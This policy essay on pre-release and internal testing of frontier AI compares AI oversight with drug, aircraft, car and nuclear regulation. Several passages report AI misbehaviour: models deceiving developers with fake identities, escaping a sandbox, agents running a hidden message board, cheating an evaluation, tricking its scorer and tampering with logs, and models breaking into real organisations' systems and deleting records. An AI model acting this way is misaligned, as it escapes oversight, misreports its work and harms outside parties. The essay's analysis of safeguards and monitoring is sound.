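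Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It found that the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones, so it gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic may therefore have been a little more cautious than necessary, but the public lost unusually little from the delay because the people defending software got much of the benefit first. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, followed in June with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Marcus credits "the Mythos moment" with persuading the White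 House to adopt some testing before release, though this testing is less open and less independent than he wants.

Governments have also asked for staged releases. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with approval for each customer, because of security concerns.

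A staged release is useful only to the extent that the company can learn from each stage. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a small staged release, and it gave a misleading result because the company was measuring whether people liked the model. The length of a stage also matters. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to catch a fault that annoys everybody, but an attacker may need weeks to find a way past the safeguards. Trusted organisations are also the customers least likely to try, so their good experience is weak evidence about the risk of misuse.

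OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers even after the wider launch. That kind of limit is useful even if the company learns nothing from it, because it keeps the most dangerous abilities away from most people.

### How much waiting is worthwhile?

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers helps show what the disagreement is about. Suppose two more weeks of testing have a 5% chance of finding a fault in the coding agent that would otherwise cause $400 million of harm before the company could recall it. Suppose also that each week of delay costs $10 million in lost sales and lost benefits to customers.

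Expected harm avoided: 0.05 × $400 million = $20 million

Cost of the delay: 2 × $10 million = $20 million

Two weeks of testing break even. More generally:

break-even delay in weeks = (chance of finding the fault × harm prevented) ÷ weekly cost of delay

The 5% is the chance that the fault exists multiplied by the chance that the testers catch it if it does. For example, there could be a 10% chance of a fault and a test that catches half of such faults. If a better test caught 80% of them, the combined chance would rise to 8% and the company could justify waiting 3.2 weeks.

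Even if two weeks of testing break even overall, the second week may not be worthwhile, because testers usually find the easy faults early. If the first week accounts for four of the five percentage points, it prevents $16 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million. The second week then prevents only $4 million for the same cost, so the company should skip it.

The amount of harm matters even more, and it depends heavily on whether the company can undo the release.

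| Illustrative case, each with a 5% chance of finding the fault | Harm prevented | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent as described | $400 million | 2 weeks |
| Harm builds up steadily, and the company can recall the agent in half the time | $200 million | 1 week |
| The company publishes the weights, so the harm continues | $4 billion | 20 weeks |
| The company counts only the harm that it would have to pay for | $50 million | Under 2 days |

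Good monitoring and a quick recall can replace some of the testing, which fits OpenAI's defence of iterative deployment. They can't if the weights are published, because the developer then can't recall the model to stop the harm at $400 million. Twenty weeks is the longest sensible delay, and if the testers run out of ideas after six weeks, the other fourteen are wasted.

Irreversible harm also strengthens the case for waiting in a way that the formula leaves out. A company that holds back its weights can still publish them later, with whatever it has learned in the meantime, but it cannot take them back once they are published. If the possible harm is many deaths, or an attack that cripples a country's power supply, an average over many launches is a poor guide, because society might not get to the later launches that are supposed to balance the loss. The decision-maker then has to ask whether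 any saving from an earlier launch would justify the risk.

Nobody knows whether 5% is right, which is the main weakness of this calculation. If the real figure is 1%, the coding agent's break-even delay falls from two weeks to less than three days. An optimist and a pessimist can put their own guesses into the same formula and reach opposite recommendations.

The bottom row of the table shows why outsiders distrust a company's own answer. The company bears most of the lost sales if it delays a release, but customers and strangers suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. Even an honest company will test too little if it considers only its own gains and losses.

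### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes hold back a model even when doing so costs them money. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against the unauthorised behaviour. The fault was therefore linked to an ability that customers wanted.

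The news came out at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on the failings in later versions. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers probably waited only about a month longer for an improved model.

Baronchelli found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was very cautious or only just cautious enough.

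Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because it has strong financial reasons to release and its competitors may be less careful. He also notes that on the same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale for more than three weeks, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into shared software. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

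OpenAI withheld the new model but kept its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the market. The two models were tested differently, so nobody can say whether Astra would have failed the test its successor failed. If it would have, OpenAI found it easier to withhold an unreleased model than to withdraw one that customers were already paying for.

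## How do other industries decide that a product may be sold?

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6.1 Astra was not fit to sell. An American carmaker makes the same kind of decision about its own brakes, because no official has to approve a new car before it goes on sale. A company that wants to sell a drug or an aircraft, or run a nuclear power station, has to convince a government agency first.

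| | New drugs (US) | Airliners (US) | Cars (US) | Nuclear power stations (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When proof is due | Before sale | Before the aircraft enters service | Before sale, but only where a standard exists | Before each stage, from construction to decommissioning |
| Who must prove it | The drug company | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The operator |
| What counts as evidence | Controlled trials and other safety data | Failure analysis against numerical targets, supported by tests | Any reasonable basis for certifying that the car meets the standards | A written argument supported by analysis, tests and operating records |
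| Who judges it | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through the manufacturer's own staff | The manufacturer, with government spot checks after sale | The operator's internal reviewers and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) |
| What happens afterwards | The company reports side effects, and the FDA can withdraw approval | Airlines carry out required checks, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the aircraft | The manufacturer reports defects and pays for recalls | The operator updates the argument and reviews it fully, normally every ten years |

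### Drugs: no approval without enough information

In 1937 the Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing whether it was poisonous. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which causes kidney failure. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the company broke the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines that contained ethanol.

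The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered almost 98% of the 240 gallons the company had distributed. The remaining six gallons or so caused all the deaths. Congress had been slow to replace the 1906 drug law, and Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, credits the disaster with hastening the 1938 Act. The Act required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe before they sold it (Ryan, *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*).

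The FDA can refuse to approve a drug even if nobody has shown it to be harmful. The grounds for refusal in the federal regulation *Refusal to approve an NDA* (eCFR) include test results that "do not show that the drug product is safe" and "insufficient information" to decide. An unclear result therefore counts against the company. The Future of Life Institute wants the same rule for the most advanced AI.

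The FDA judges a drug for the use stated on its label. Every drug has side effects, so the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when used as labelled. The company usually shows the benefit in a controlled trial, which assigns some patients to the drug and others to a placebo or another treatment. Without that comparison, nobody could tell the drug's effect from a natural recovery.

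Even this system leaves room for argument about how much proof is enough. *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reads the draft as making one good trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a rare side effect, so companies must keep reporting bad reactions after the drug is on sale.

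### Airliners: one catastrophe in a billion hours

The FAA approves the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer works out how each system could fail and shows that failures with worse consequences are less likely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the limits as averages per flight hour. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a "major" failure, which might injure passengers; once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" one, which might kill a few people; and about once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

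The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10 million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures

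1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion flight hours for each one

A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so manufacturers can't establish the figure with test flights. They calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent, so the FAA also expects manufacturers to look for a common cause, such as a fire that would destroy both systems.

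The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure happens. The FAA acknowledges that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, and in those cases it looks for a disciplined development process that finds and corrects errors in the requirements, the design and the finished system.

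Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification, but two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The ban on single failures covers only those with catastrophic effects, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

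The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and its staff did not tell the FAA officials responsible for pilot training that the software could now operate at low speed. Those officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. After the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

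The aircraft was certified before it was sold, but the people judging it lacked facts they needed. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the 2024 guidance does this. The guidance still lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly if they can recognise the warning and the task isn't too demanding, but manufacturers should now verify both conditions with pilots and other specialists.

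### Cars: sell first, with a signature

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for brakes, seat belts, crash protection and the like, but it does not approve cars itself. Under NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025), the manufacturer uses "reasonable care" to certify that each car meets the standards, and fixes a permanent label to the car that says so. NHTSA encourages manufacturers to run the tests in its standards.

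The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, checks cars after they go on sale rather than approving them beforehand. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency selects some models each year, buys them from ordinary dealers to get what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. A failed test can lead to an investigation and a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to notify NHTSA, and must then tell the owners and fix the cars, usually for free. Manufacturers also send NHTSA quarterly reports that might reveal defects early.

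Recalls often leave dangerous cars on the road. Recalls of more than a million vehicles have a completion rate of only 49%, partly because manufacturers struggle to trace so many owners and run short of parts (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

Self-certification also needs a standard to certify against. The law requires standards to be stated in "objective terms". If no standard covers a new feature, the manufacturer can sell it and leave any problems to be dealt with under the defect rules, perhaps after somebody has been hurt. Frontier AI would have this difficulty almost everywhere, because nobody has agreed what a developer should certify.

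### Nuclear power: an argument before every stage

A new nuclear power station may be one of only a few of its kind, so its operator can't rely on the record of a large fleet. In Britain the operator writes a safety case instead. *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, says there should be a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. The operator might claim that the fuel will keep its radioactive products contained during normal operation and foreseeable faults, and support this with calculations, experiments and operating records. British law also requires the operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting a fixed limit may not be enough.

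The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants the operator to show how it will control each hazard "before any associated risks materially exist". An early safety case can be mostly principles and intentions, but the operator needs an adequate case for each stage before that stage begins. At Sizewell C in Suffolk, ONR held back the site licence in 2022 over the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land. It granted the licence once the company had settled both, but the company still needed further permission to start nuclear construction (ONR, 2024). It will need permission again for the main stages of building and commissioning.

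A nuclear plant's operator does much of the checking. Under *LC 14*, ONR's guide to the licence condition on safety documents, the most safety-significant safety cases may have to be assessed by people who neither wrote them nor run the plant. This assessment comes before ONR decides whether to intervene.

Writing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry criticised safety cases that were written to argue that an aircraft was safe, without seriously examining why it might not be. Staff at the Nimrod's base did not know that its original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal gave full access to it. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, reprints these criticisms as a warning to its own inspectors.

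### What carries over to AI

The burden of proof carries over most easily, because a government could place it on AI developers without borrowing anything from medicine or engineering.

Some AI products can be tested for a defined use, but the models underneath them hardly can. The maker of the coding agent could label it for editing the customer's own software projects with permission prompts switched on, and not for use on systems that control medical equipment. Testers would then know which conditions to recreate. A general-purpose model has no such label, because the same model may also give legal advice, help with biology homework and keep a lonely person company. Labels have limits for drugs too, since American doctors may legally prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Someone who wants to use the agent to break into a hospital's network will likewise ignore its label.

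Monitoring after sale should work better for AI than for cars, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, while carmakers may never reach half the owners of a recalled car. Developers cannot recall published weights that people have already downloaded. NHTSA buys cars from dealers to test them, and outside testers could cheaply do the same for AI by opening an ordinary account and testing the version that customers get, safeguards included.

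The statistics carry over much less well. A drug trial measures the effect on a group of patients who resemble the drug's future users. Some harms from AI can be tested this way. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to a flattering or a blunter chatbot and compare their mental health after a month, so campaigners who want chatbots tested like drugs have a reasonable analogy. The analogy fails for cyberattacks, because one skilled attacker among a million customers may do nearly all the damage, and the average customer's experience reveals almost nothing about that risk. It is also harder to weigh benefits against risks as the FDA does, because a patient usually receives the benefit and bears the risk, while the coding agent's customer gets the benefit and a stranger may suffer the break-in.

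Deliberate attacks also make the aircraft calculation unreliable. Suppose the agent refuses 99% of requests for attack tools, and a separate filter catches 99% of the answers that get through. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one success in 10,000 requests. But an attacker can keep trying until some wording gets past both, then reuse it and share it. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, and ONR's safety-case guide covers nuclear safety but leaves security to separate documents. The agent's maker can't set attacks aside like this, because they are among the main ways its product could cause serious harm. It also couldn't divide up a total allowance as the Concorde regulators did, because nobody knows even roughly how many ways a general-purpose model can fail.

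Frequent updates are a more practical problem. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* gives the FDA 180 days to approve a drug application or explain what is wrong with it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a model could be replaced before a review of that length ended. The FAA's approach to modifications is easier to adapt. The manufacturer always assesses how a change affects the existing safety analysis, but the result can range from a short statement that the analysis still holds to a largely new analysis. The pace of AI updates is also partly a choice. Aircraft manufacturers have to justify each design change, and might make changes more often otherwise. AI developers would probably slow down under the same requirement.

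For the most severe risks, the nuclear model seems the closest fit, because it doesn't depend on a large fleet or an average user and leaves room to discuss attackers and uncertainty openly. Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. But ONR expects an operator to show that it understands the behaviour of any novel system well enough. Reactor designers can appeal to well-tested physics, whereas AI developers still can't reliably predict a new model's behaviour from its design and training. A regulator that applied ONR's standard strictly would probably have to keep the most capable models off the market for now. One that relaxed it would have to say how much less understanding it would accept.

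## Does "before release" mean before public launch or before any use?

A British nuclear operator has to justify each stage of a plant's life before it begins. Promises about AI usually name only one stage, deployment, and don't say when it starts. Some people mean the day a product goes on general sale, while others mean the day the company starts using it internally, which can be months earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first.

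Suppose the maker of the coding agent finishes a new model in January, lets its 300 engineers use it from February, tests it for dangerous abilities in April and launches it in May. The company can truthfully say it tested the model before release. But the agent had been reading the company's code and running commands on its servers for two months before the tests, which came too late to prevent anything that went wrong in that time.

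### Harm before launch

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, contrasts AI with products such as cars and toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers. Thieves could steal its weights and use them to do harm. Employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company.

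Theft is the hardest of these to fit into a testing schedule. A company can end the risks of using a model by switching it off, but somebody can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, to secure the weights they have before building anything more powerful, and to avoid developing models they couldn't handle safely. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It still thinks tests before launch are probably necessary, because outsiders can misuse a model too.

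METR's case was mostly theoretical at the time. Events in 2026 strongly supported the part about models acting on their own, though they are not evidence about theft or misuse by staff. For example, the long-running model that OpenAI let some employees use spent an hour during a task finding a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. It then uploaded its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI reports that earlier models had given up at that point.

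After pausing access, OpenAI decided for itself when to restore it. The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticizes OpenAI for never publishing the standard it applied. The criticism seems fair, because outsiders bear some of the risk from internal use and cannot tell what standard the model had to meet.

### When the test does the damage

The more serious cases happened during safety tests. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's August 2026 report found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents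 had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The commentary *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* says that agents had been running a message board since early May. OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it by other means within days.

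On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth case in August. Each time, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records there. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside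 systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had also misbehaved, by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursuing their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of anything this serious. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope.

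All four cases arose in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so a rule requiring testing before release would not have prevented them. A capability evaluation is itself a risky use of a model, because testers switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, then give it tools, plenty of time and an instruction to attack something. Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

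The developer therefore has to make the test safe before it knows how capable the model is. It can do this by planning for the strongest result it thinks possible, which is one practical use for the forecasts METR wants. For the coding agent, someone who did not build the test environment should check that it has no outside connection and that separate copies of the agent cannot communicate. Telling the agent that it is offline does not replace this check. The developer should also keep logs where the agent cannot alter them and have a monitor that can stop a run in progress.

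Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like this. But another monitor, which reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

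Good records also help a company find past incidents. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. It later scanned about 481 million and found no others as severe. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

### The "experimental" Gemini

Even a promise to test before public launch doesn't settle what counts as a launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "Experimental", saying that the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins". Within days, Google had offered it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, without having published a safety report.

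On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the model's production launch. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the missing card appeared to break a promise Google had made at the White House in 2023. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* reports that Google did not answer the magazine's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

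Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and changed the label to "Preview" at the same time. The card contained only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific results. The document described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

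In August, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They rejected the defence that the model was "experimental", writing that if anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), asks Google to adopt that definition, set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and say which governments and outside groups test each model, and when.

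Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google statement saying that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders help check its models for safety, including Gemini 2.5. But Google also told TIME that it had given the Institute the model only after its release on 25 March.

Nothing in this record shows that Google skipped its own tests, and the Seoul text calls for outside evaluation only "as appropriate". PauseAI itself says that the late report broke the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. Its complaint about the separate promise to explain how governments were involved is stronger, because Google did not explain this when reporters asked. The "experimental" label was still a poor excuse, because Google described experimental releases as a limited way to collect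 feedback, but this one was open to everybody.

Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report for Deep Research, a tool released in February 2025, 22 days late. It published none for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". xAI had still not published one for Grok 4 when the parliamentarians wrote their letter, more than a month after the model's release.

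### Limited access, published weights and updates

The parliamentarians' definition deals with misleading labels, but it does not cover a model that only some outsiders can use. Anthropic never made Claude Mythos Preview publicly accessible, but it gave the model to selected organisations, which used it on real software. A developer should count any use by outsiders as a release, whatever the label or the number of customers, and real work by its own staff as internal deployment.

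A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so publication needs its own safety check beforehand. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends testing before release whether further training could undo the model's safety features. Good results from a hosted version don't show whether those features would survive retraining, because customers of a hosted product cannot freely retrain the model.

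Updates can also change a product substantially after launch. Partnership on AI encourages developers to repeat their checks after a significant update, such as one that greatly expands what a model can do, poses new risks or connects it to live databases. This would cover a coding agent that gained access to customers' email. It might not have covered the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI expected to be subtle. A developer that retests only after updates it considers significant will not retest after one it wrongly considers minor.

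A safer rule is to run a basic set of tests after every change and add others depending on what changed. New weights need new capability and behaviour tests. If the coding agent's maker loosens the agent's filter, it should repeat the safeguard evaluation. If it lets the agent run more commands without asking permission, it should test again whether the agent causes accidental damage or follows planted instructions. The maker could release an urgent security fix first and run the full tests afterwards.

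The company should also compare each version with the last one it fully tested. Suppose each update raises the rate of wrongly deleted files by 5%, which looks too small to matter on its own. After ten updates, the rate is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original.

### A minimum wait before internal use

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (November 2026), annawang suggests that legislators require a minimum wait of 10 calendar days, possibly rising to 90, before internal deployment. For each checkpoint, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Until the wait ended, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. The proposal allows training because, annawang argues, blocking it would encourage developers to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

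Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so an auditor with access could later confirm which version the company was using. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently cannot confirm that a published safety assessment describes the system they are using. A fingerprint of the weights would solve only part of this problem, because it would not reveal whether the coding agent's maker had changed the filter or the permission settings.

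The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period, so a developer could not avoid it by making a series of small improvements. Models below some minimum level of ability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

Ten days is not much time for testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks, and ten calendar days contain at most eight business days. The proposal allows longer waits later because some problems, such as those involving groups of agents or very long tasks, take more time to appear.

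It is also unclear whether a corrected checkpoint should need a new wait. Suppose the coding agent's maker files a fingerprint on 1 March, finds on 9 March that the model sometimes deletes backups, and files a corrected version on 12 March. If every checkpoint needs its own wait, the engineers cannot use the correction until 22 March, and the company has a reason to leave small faults unfixed. If sufficiently similar checkpoints can share a wait, the engineers can start on 12 March, but somebody has to judge the similarity. A shorter second wait, long enough to repeat the tests that the correction could affect, might be a fair compromise.

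A company that waits before using a new model loses the work the model would have done. If the model makes 300 engineers 10% more productive, a wait of eight working days loses 300 × 8 × 0.1 = 240 engineer-days. A 90-day wait, or about 64 working days, loses about 1,920. With a 90-day wait, a company that finished a new model every three months would always be working with the previous one, and would fall behind any rival that did not wait.

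Anthropic's chief executive suggests a narrower rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company would initially wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

Forecasters who want AI development to slow down expect these waits to slow it only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect a 60-day wait to delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait to delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep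 using an earlier model that is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. If they are roughly right, the main reason for a short wait is the testing that developers do during it.

Waiting also delays what a developer can learn from using the model for real work. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and *Joey KL's Shortform* suggests gradual deployment, including internal use, as an extra check. Experience with OpenAI's long-running model supports this, since its failures appeared in use after tests had missed them. Even after the wait, it makes sense to begin internal use with a small, closely monitored group.

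Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The public may therefore wait much longer to use them than Anthropic's own researchers. Patel (2026) proposes the reverse order in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, requiring 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. He argues that if a company cannot control a model well enough for the public to use it, the company should not trust it to help build the next generation of AI.

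This argument is persuasive for models that act on their own, but less so for misuse. A company can vet its employees, while a public launch also gives access to people who want to attack hospitals. A model could be safe enough for supervised work inside the company and still be too dangerous to release publicly.

### What should be known at each gate

The dangers change from one stage to the next, so passing one gate does not show that a product would pass the others. After an update, the product should go back through every gate whose evidence the update affects.

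| Gate | New danger | What the developer should know first |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Thieves could steal a more capable model, and agents could cause harm during training or tests | What the next version will probably be able to do, whether security is strong enough for it, and whether the test environments are really isolated |
| Internal use | Staff could misuse the model, or it could damage real systems or interfere with research | What this checkpoint can do at its best, how it behaves on long tasks, and whether monitors can stop it in time |
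| Limited access | The model reaches outsiders' systems and data | Who will use it and for what, whether the safeguards work in the version they will get, and how quickly the company can withdraw it |
| Public launch | Anyone can use it, including determined attackers | Whether the safeguards hold up under sustained attack, and whether the residual risk is within a limit set beforehand |
| Open weights | Others can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies | What the model can do after others retrain it, and whether the risk is tolerable without filters, monitoring or recall |

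## What kind of evidence would show that a system is safe?

At every gate, a developer must decide whether its test results are good enough to go on. A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision, so that other people can check it for mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since made safety cases part of their safety policies.

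### The parts of a safety case

The writer starts with a top claim, which must be possible to disprove. "Our coding agent is safe" is too vague. "The agent takes a destructive action that nobody approved in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions" is much better, because a customer's records could show that it is false.

The developer should next define the setting by stating which version of the model is used, which tools and permissions it has, who uses it and for how long. This is harder for AI than for older technologies. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers build an aircraft system to a specification, while AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A supplier may also change a model without telling a company that has built a product on it.

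The evidence includes test results, usage logs and design records. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the agent deleted nothing it shouldn't have in 2,000 practice sessions. That result supports a claim about how the agent will behave for customers only if the sessions resemble customers' work, and the argument has to include reasons to think they do.

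Finally, the writer lists the defeaters, which are facts that would undo the claim. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had accidentally wiped a few users' home directories. The users had given it full access to their computers and run it without a sandbox. Any safety case that relied on the sandbox should have listed "the customer switches it off" as a defeater. The writer can then show that this won't happen, add another protection, or accept the remaining risk and say why.

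### "No test found a problem"

A company that reports only that no test found a problem has an incentive to test less, because fewer tests are less likely to find one. If the coding agent's maker never tries the agent on a database, the company won't find any problems with how the agent handles databases.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the opposite rule for high-risk AI. A regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI's help and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. Missing evidence would count against the developer, as it does against a drug company. The limits should specify a time period but don't. A company that releases ten models a year could create ten times as much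 risk under a per-model limit as under the same limit per year.

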